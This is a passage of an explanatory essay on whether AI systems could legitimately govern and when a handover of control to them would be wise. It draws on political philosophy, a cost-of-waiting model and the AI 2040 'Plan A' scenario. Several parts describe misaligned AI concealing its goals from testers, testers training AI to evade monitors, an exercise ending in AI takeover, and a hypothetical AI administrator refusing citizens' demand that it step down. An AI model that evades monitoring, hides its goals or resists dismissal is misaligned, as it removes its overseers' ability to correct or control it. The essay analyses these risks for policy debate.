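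These replies show that majority rule also needs a justification, but not that knowledge provides one. Estlund allowed in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that bosses can be legitimate if their claim rests on something other than knowing best. According to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, the philosopher Jason Brennan avoids the fallacy differently, by arguing that ignorant and irrational voters should not have power over others. This does not require saying that experts are entitled to that power. But even if every human voter were too ignorant to rule, it would not follow that an AI system had a right to rule.

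Estlund also distinguishes legitimacy from authority. Enoch explains in *On Estlund's democratic authority* that a state is legitimate if the process behind its commands makes it permissible to enforce them, and has authority if its commands create duties. An AI system that always found the fairest tax rate would give people a good reason to pay that rate, but only because the rate was fair. They would have the same reason if they had read the figure in a newspaper.

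### What rulers owe an explanation for

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Seth Lazar asks what the powerful use their power for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to have it. Good results bear only on the first question. He writes that people have reason to overthrow even a "wise and benign" dictator, because they are not his equals and do not govern themselves.

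Lazar argues that reasonably competent citizens must be able to tell whether those who govern them have the right to do so and are following the rules. In one of his examples, a town uses a computer to pick 100 special litter constables at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders someone to pick up litter that she didn't drop. She cannot find out whether he is a constable, so Lazar doubts that the order gives her any reason to obey. The town failed to give the constables authority because it appointed them in secret.

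The powerful therefore owe explanations to the whole political community as well as to the people they make decisions about. On Lazar's account, though, citizens don't need to know how a model works internally, and officials don't have to explain every decision as long as they could explain any one of them if asked. For a system that awards benefits, they would have to show what rule it applies, what evidence it uses, who authorised it, whether it treats similar claimants alike, and whether a trivial change in the data would reverse a decision. This sort of explanation revealed that Robodebt averaged people's incomes without the authority to do so. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly holds that people must be able to understand the rules that govern them but need not be able to analyse every output.

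One objection is that a government could be legitimate without anyone being able to tell, just as a woman can own a house after a fire destroys the deeds. Lazar thinks equality is different, because people's relations with one another depend partly on how they understand those relations. If you can't tell whether others are treating you as an equal, he argues, then they aren't. That seems too strong, since an employee who can't see the payroll may still earn exactly what her colleagues earn. But she has no way to object if that changes.

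Another objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would take a drug that works over one that doctors understand better. Lazar replies that drugs go through trials, and that patients have reason to trust their doctors, whose interests match theirs. He thinks these conditions often fail when governments use algorithms. For example, if a judge jails a defendant because software predicts a new offence, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released.

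In a society with aligned AI, though, the interests would match and the trust would be deserved, so the medical comparison is much harder to dismiss. Lazar can still argue from self-government. He describes someone who follows an astrologer in everything and, by luck, does well. On his view, this person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. But a good AI system would not succeed by luck. Citizens who relied on it might be more like John Hardwig's patient, who reasonably believes her cardiologist, although she, unlike them, can go to another doctor.

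### Three administrators

Suppose an aligned AI administrator sets a country's budget and runs its hospitals and pension fund, and people live well. If citizens vote every four years on whether to keep it, independent economists can follow its accounts, and enough trained officials are ready to take over, then people still have effective control and this is not a handover.

It is hard to say what these people have lost. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-designed representative democracy already lets a particularly competent group of citizens rule, with considerable freedom between elections. The voters hired the administrator, which answers Estlund's question of what makes it boss. Danaher might still object that voting every four years is a limited form of participation, but so is voting for a parliament.

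Now suppose the administrator explains everything as clearly as before, but nobody can dismiss it. An instrumentalist should not mind as long as the results stay the same. Lazar would object to it, as he does to the benign dictator, even though it fully meets the demand for understanding. So people must want more from government than to understand it.

If today's citizens want the administrator to step down and it refuses, it is not aligned with them, though it might be obeying their grandparents, who installed it and told it never to leave. The grandparents may have had good reasons, such as fear of a demagogue. Constitutions also bind later generations, but most allow amendment.

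In the remaining case, people can dismiss the administrator but no longer know how to judge it. They re-elect it every time because life is good. Suppose it makes an honest mistake and earns the pension fund 4% a year when it could have earned 5%. After 40 years, each €100 has grown to about €480 instead of €704, so pensions are 32% smaller than they could have been. Voters don't notice because their pensions still grow every year, and none of them could have worked out the better figure.

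An instrumentalist has reason to care about this loss, since an aligned system can still make mistakes and understanding helps people find them. In this respect, people who keep the vote but cannot judge their administrator may be worse off than people who understand it but cannot dismiss it. Those who understand it could point out an error, and an administrator that cared about their pensions would correct it. The voters' advantage is that if they relearn how pension funds work, they already have the power to act on what they learn, and an aligned administrator would presumably teach them if they asked.

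### Those who would welcome AI rule

Many people already have a low opinion of those who govern them. *How the World Lives with AI*, by the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that in 2025, 37% of people agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. It also reports that 58% trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives. The project surveyed more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds.

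Neither figure shows that most people want AI to govern. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* describes the 37% view as what "the global public consistently reported", though it is a minority view. The project says agreement rose slightly from round to round, but with about 1,000 people in a round, a change of a point or two could be chance. The trust question asked how far people trust chatbots "to act in their best interests", and people seem to have rated chatbots and representatives separately rather than choosing between them. Participants answered through an AI-enabled interface, which may have put off people who dislike AI.

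Someone could also agree that AI would decide better without agreeing that it should be in charge, which is Estlund's distinction again. While 55% said they trust AI chatbots, only about 34% trust the companies that make them, so people might object to an AI administrator because of who supplied it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that most people remain sceptical of AI in the public sector. Its 2025 survey asked how likely government agencies were to meet expectations such as cutting costs and protecting personal data when they use AI. A person could trust a chatbot and still doubt that her tax office would use one well.

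People who would welcome AI rule can also argue for it without relying on polls. For someone whose local officials take bribes, the realistic alternative to an AI administrator is those officials rather than a well-informed democracy, so she has little understanding or participation to lose. Others may not want to spend their evenings on the budget. If they freely choose to leave it to a system that handles it well, insisting that they take part shows little respect for their choice. This defence is strongest when they can change their minds, as they can if they are able to judge the administrator and dismiss it.

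Robin Hanson questions why it should matter so much whether humans rule the future. He regards AI systems as humanity's descendants, because people make them and they inherit much of what earlier people thought and wrote. Biological descendants would also develop values that people today would find strange, and they would not take orders from their ancestors. Anyone who accepts this from great-great-grandchildren needs a reason to object when AI systems do the same. On this view, a society still understands itself if its AI members understand it, and Danaher is wrong to require in his first premise that the understanding be human.

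One possible reason is that great-great-grandchildren will have experiences of their own, and nobody knows whether AI systems do. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 36.3% of people had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious, but a system trained on human writing could give that impression whether or not it has experiences. Another possible reason is that biological descendants take over as their ancestors die, whereas AI systems could take over from people who are still alive. Parents may be proud that their children understand the world better than they do, and still expect to keep their own vote.

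## The case for caution before a handover

Joe Carlsmith asked that people understand what rule by AI systems would involve before it begins. Even someone who would welcome such rule may still think it unwise to begin sooner. Nobody knows how a handover would turn out. If it went badly, people might be unable to undo it, and they would be less likely to notice because they would have lost track of what the AI systems were doing. Anything they learn beforehand can still change the decision, so it may be worth waiting to learn more even if the handover would probably go well.

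A government can usually try out a reform, such as a new tax, see what happens and repeal it if it fails. After a handover to AI systems, people may be unable to see what happens, so they have to do more of their learning in advance.

### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of waiting before an irreversible decision. They called it quasi-option value. Suppose, as an invented example, that a government can fell a forest for timber worth €12 million. The standing forest is worth €20 million if a rare plant there yields a medicine, and nothing if it doesn't. The odds are even, so the standing forest is worth €10 million on average, and felling it looks better.

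Now suppose a study will settle the question within a year. If the plant is useful, the government keeps a forest worth €20 million. If it isn't, the government can still sell the timber for €12 million. The average is €16 million, which is €4 million more than the timber is worth, so it is worth paying up to €4 million to wait for the study, even though felling was the better bet without it. The calculation only compares averages, so it holds even if the government isn't averse to risk.

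The same reasoning gives a rule for a handover. Waiting pays when

p × q × (S − B) > c

Here p is the chance that the handover would go badly, and q is the chance that waiting would reveal this in time. S is the value of keeping control, B is the value of the bad result, and c is the cost of waiting. Waiting changes the outcome only if the handover would have gone badly and people find this out in time. The chance of that is p × q, and people then keep S instead of ending up with B. For the forest, the left side is 0.5 × 1 × (20 − 12), which is the same €4 million.

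If p is 0.1, q is 0.5 and S − B is 100, waiting is worthwhile as long as it means giving up less than 5. People should therefore be willing to give up as much as 5% of what a bad handover would destroy, even though they think the handover has a 90% chance of going well. The numbers are made up, but they show that the argument doesn't require disaster to be likely.

The rule assumes that people could never reverse a bad handover. If they could notice and fully reverse nine in ten of them, waiting would be worth only 0.5, so a handover that is easy to undo needs much less preparation. The rule also ignores false alarms. Suppose a good handover would add 20 to the value of keeping control, and waiting would wrongly stop one good handover in ten. With a 0.9 chance that the handover is good, the expected loss from false alarms is 0.9 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.8. Waiting would then be worthwhile only if the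 delay itself lost no more than 3.2.

The rule does not justify waiting forever either, because people are likely to find the easier faults first. Suppose people have a 20% chance each year of finding a fault they missed in earlier years. With the same p and S − B, the first year of study is worth 2, and each later year is worth 20% less than the one before. If each year of delay loses 1, waiting is worthwhile for four years but not for a fifth.

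### What waiting could cost

About 60 million people die each year, and very capable AI might save many of them. Suppose a good handover would save 30 million lives a year, while a bad one would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive. If a handover now has a 10% chance of going badly and waiting would halve that chance, waiting saves an expected 400 million lives, which would justify about 13 years of delay. If the chance is 1%, it would justify only 16 months. People who think a handover is fairly safe therefore have a serious humanitarian reason to hurry. The case for caution is much stronger if future generations count, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003).

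Researchers can use AI to develop a drug while people still test and approve it, so the only deaths that count against delaying a handover are those that a handover would prevent and AI under human control would not. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to a scenario for a deliberate handover in 2040, hopes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that AI could cure cancer by 2035, with people still in charge.

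A country that waits alone may gain little. If its rival hands control to AI anyway and the result is bad for everyone, what the cautious country learned by waiting makes no difference. If there is only a one-in-five chance that rivals also hold back, the value of waiting falls from 5 to 1. The cautious country may also fall behind, and Carl Shulman thinks the fear of this could drive governments to automate their armies.

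A joint delay gets harder to maintain the longer it lasts. Alexander points out that the New START arms treaty between the United States and Russia was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He also reports an estimate that China or the United States could hide about 1.5% of its AI chips from the other. Those chips might take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. But as chips and algorithms improve, anyone will eventually be able to hide enough hardware to train dangerous AI.

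People are also dangerous rulers. Alexander mentions nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which an aligned AI system might prevent. As long as people keep working on alignment, the risk from AI falls while these other risks add up, so at some point further delay does more harm than good. He thinks that point is decades away rather than centuries. Suppose waiting ten years lowers the chance of a failed handover by 5 percentage points, while human rule carries a 0.2% chance each year of an equally bad catastrophe, a risk that AI would remove. Waiting then adds about 2 points of risk, so it is still worthwhile. If the yearly chance is 1%, waiting adds nearly 10 points, which outweighs the benefit.

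People may also gain little from waiting, because they could test a misaligned system for years and learn little about its goals if it hides them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, discussed this danger in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

His team has run about 100 exercises in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. One began with an agreement to slow AI development. The players limited how much computing power companies could use for it, but couldn't see what the companies did with that power. Few people could work with the AI systems, so the players had made little progress on alignment after several years. Then a new administration lifted the limits and misaligned AI took over. An exercise shows what its players find plausible and can't establish what would happen, but this one illustrates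 that q depends on how people use the time gained by slowing down.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed published plan for a deliberate handover is *AI 2040*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit whose earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described a race that ended in disaster. The group describes the new plan, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction, and as "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

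*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) gives a year-by-year account in which the American president proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, each country inspects the other's, and all new training stops while engineers install equipment to monitor it. Training resumes in 2030, but developers now have to publish how they train each model. This lets outsiders look for hidden loyalties and helps companies in other countries catch up, so that no single group controls the best AI.

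Each side can also destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapses. The United States builds its new centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so that neither would have to bomb the other's home territory.

By 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and governments stop companies from making it more capable. Companies can still make more copies, but governments cap the number of chips and robots to limit economic growth to about one doubling a year. At that rate, the economy would still be 32 times as large after five years. AI systems and robots do about 20% of all labour by value in 2032 and about 85% in 2035. According to 80,000 Hours, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. Hamamoto, who read the version available in October, gives 17% for 2038. People without jobs live on a "citizen's dividend", which the government pays from the sale of permits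 for chips and robots.

Kokotajlo argues that the dividend spreads economic power more widely than faster growth without it would. But people would then depend on their governments for nearly all their income, a dependence that worries Kulveit and colleagues. They might also struggle to follow events. When asked whether people could keep up with AI systems that think 100 times as fast, Kokotajlo said that society would change at a rate somewhere between human speed and AI speed, and that he expected the experience to be "very bewildering and scary". So people could lose much of their ability to understand what is happening years before the planned handover, even though the scenario is meant to keep them in control.

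During the pause, huge numbers of AI systems work on alignment. People at first assume these systems may be misaligned, so AI monitors from other companies watch everything they do. Testers keep training AI systems to slip past the monitors so that engineers can fix the gaps. Researchers then change the training and study the results until they understand fairly well how a model comes to be honest. Kokotajlo thinks this could produce AI researchers that are honest in practice, though nobody could guarantee their honesty in every situation. Those researchers would look for new designs with stronger guarantees. If they found none, he said, "we can just keep extending things".

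In the scenario they succeed, and the handover happens in 2040. Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, describes it as giving AI the "sovereignty layer" of government while people keep the "policy layer". Presidents still make day-to-day decisions, but if one attempts a coup or orders a nuclear attack for no reason, the AI system that controls the missiles refuses. Alexander says this is his own opinion and that the AI Futures Project has not endorsed it. Hamamoto describes a broader transfer, in which people hand over more and more institutions and equipment until they could not shut the AI systems down even if they wanted to.

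The two layers may be hard to separate. If a new parliament voted to take the missiles back, the AI system might treat the vote as ordinary policy or as an attack on the arrangement it was installed to protect. People would also be making policy for an economy in which AI did nearly all the work. If they could no longer tell good policy from bad, a president's decisions might be little more than a formality, like a constitutional monarch's signature on a law.

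### The authors' odds and their critics

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, compared Plan A with the alternatives in a supplement that Hamamoto summarises. The middle columns of this table give Lifland's estimates, assuming the United States starts carrying out each plan in early 2029. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of the odds that each plan happens.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance it happens |
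|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified slowdown with China (Plan A) | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| Sabotaging China's AI projects | about 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| American regulation without a deal | about 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| Leading company slows down by itself | about 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| Race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures. Other authors' guesses differ widely, and their estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover in the race range from 10% to 55%. Kokotajlo, speaking from memory in the interview, gave slightly different figures, putting the chance of something like Plan A at 5% to 20% and the chance of total catastrophe under it at about 15%.

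Lifland estimates that people are nearly three times as likely to avoid a takeover with a verified slowdown as with a race. This supports the case for waiting, but it is a guess by people who designed the slowdown plan and want governments to adopt it. The improvement also depends on openness and monitoring, not just extra time. Lifland still gives the plan a 28% chance of ending in takeover, and all five authors rate the race as the most likely outcome.

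Critics find the politics the least convincing part. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political change the policy needs. He cites the authors' own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. The deal begins in 2029, so by that estimate it has only about an even chance of surviving intact until the handover in 2040. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that governments would leave such dangerous technology to private companies, and thought they were more likely to take the companies over.

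The economist James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whose commentary Hamamoto summarises, doubts that a rich economy could grow by 50% in one year, as America's does in the 2032 chapter. He also doubts that people would accept the collapse in employment. Much slower growth would leave the plan with less money for its dividend, but it would also give people more time to understand what was happening to them.

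Some people who worry more about AI think Plan A doesn't wait long enough. Kokotajlo said that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, expect the plan to fail before AI can help with alignment, because officials will approve systems that only seem aligned. He also thinks that if the plan fails, it will probably be because regulators approve a dangerous system by mistake, most likely in the first few years, when they have the least experience.

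These critics' main alternative is to halt frontier development indefinitely. Plan A is sympathetic to this and says it might even be better than its own proposal, but it expects a halt to collapse within a decade or so. Researchers would have learned less about alignment by then, because they would not have had more capable systems to study. Kokotajlo said he might switch to favouring a halt if he became convinced that such deals could last for decades. The choice between the two plans therefore depends largely on how long a deal would hold and how much people would learn in that time.

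### "Pacing the Frontier"

Support for slowing down grew inside the AI companies in 2026. In late July more than 1,000 of their employees signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to deliberately pace the development of automated AI research. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Their support matters because they know the technology well and many of them would profit from going faster. But their companies are still delegating more of their research to AI, and neither the letter nor the essay obliges anybody to stop.

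The AI Futures Project has since moved towards rules that the United States could adopt without waiting for China, and it suggested several in August. One would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers. Another would let them automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier, which would give people time to find a new model's faults before it helped to build its successor. On 30 September Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that the leading companies use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and that cutting this to around 10% would significantly slow the race.

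A common objection is that China would catch up. Kokotajlo concedes that it would, slightly, but replies that Chinese companies make much of their progress by building on American work, so slower American progress would slow them too. He also thinks China would take an American proposal more seriously if the United States had already made sacrifices. He is convinced that China would not overtake the United States in the few weeks he would allow for negotiating a plan, but a delay of several years without a deal would be much riskier.

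Others oppose slowing down because technology has usually made people better off. Alexander agrees with much of this and calls preventing technological progress "historically one of the worst possible bets". He expects the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen to object to Plan A, and answers that growth under the plan, though slowed, would still be faster than the fast growth they have in mind. That answer holds only if AI is about to become as powerful as he believes. If Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are right that adoption will take decades, there will be little explosive growth to slow, and strict controls could needlessly delay useful products.

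AI companies also have a commercial reason to resist Plan A, which would make them publish the methods that keep them ahead of competitors. Kokotajlo thinks only governments could make them do it. The authors told Axios' *First look* that they know they face a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China, and that their audience probably won't listen. In early October Hamamoto judged the real world to be closest to the race, because countries and companies were still competing hard and spending relatively little on safety. So the case for slowing down has prominent supporters, but its opponents will get the faster pace by default unless governments act.

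### Conditions for a handover

People could also make a handover depend on conditions rather than a date. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* proposes conditions for deferring to AI systems, which means letting them do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. The systems must not be scheming against people, and they must be aligned enough and good enough at those tasks to handle what comes next. Redwood Research also thinks it is safest to defer to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, because people eventually lose the ability to control more capable ones.

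These conditions are about the AI systems, but people could wrongly judge that the systems meet them and would then need a way to recover. Another condition could therefore be that people have tested switching back. Hospitals regularly run their backup generators because an untested generator may not start. A benefits agency could likewise make its payments without its AI system for one week a year, which would keep its clerks in practice and show how long it takes to switch back. Some drills should come without warning, because a planned drill in a quiet week would be easier than a real emergency.

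Plan A requires reversibility for most of its course, which is possible because each country can destroy the other's new data centres. But after the handover, people can no longer shut everything down. They depend on having been right about alignment, so the plan needs especially strong evidence that the AI systems are aligned before the handover.

Independent AI advisers could supply some of the evidence. In Plan A, monitors from different companies check one another's systems, and citizens have honest advisers that could warn them if they were losing power. People would have to test the advisers with questions whose answers humans could check themselves. Somebody must also act on the advice. In one of the AI Futures Project's exercises, AI systems at several companies warned everyone who would listen that they probably could not align the next generation, and the human chief executives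 told the systems to go faster. A rule could stop leaders from overriding such warnings by automatically postponing a handover whenever an adviser with a good record objected.

Public reporting would let many more people look for faults. Kokotajlo compares it to the list of ingredients on a food packet, which doesn't prove the food is healthy but makes a false claim easier to expose. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditors would probably be enough. He distrusts this approach because companies or governments could corrupt a few auditors. The auditors would also have less information and nobody outside to discuss it with. But publishing everything would help a secret project copy the methods. Publication also stops being useful once no outsider can understand what the companies publish.

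Whoever approves the handover needs to know how good these checks are. Researchers in Plan A build misaligned AI systems to study them, and they could mix these with ordinary systems and ask the regulators which to approve. If the regulators rejected only half of the misaligned systems, q would be about 0.5 for faults of that kind, and probably lower for faults that nobody had thought to plant. Repeating the test each year with new faults would show whether the regulators were getting better. If they weren't, it would be hard to justify either trusting their approval or continuing to wait in the same way.
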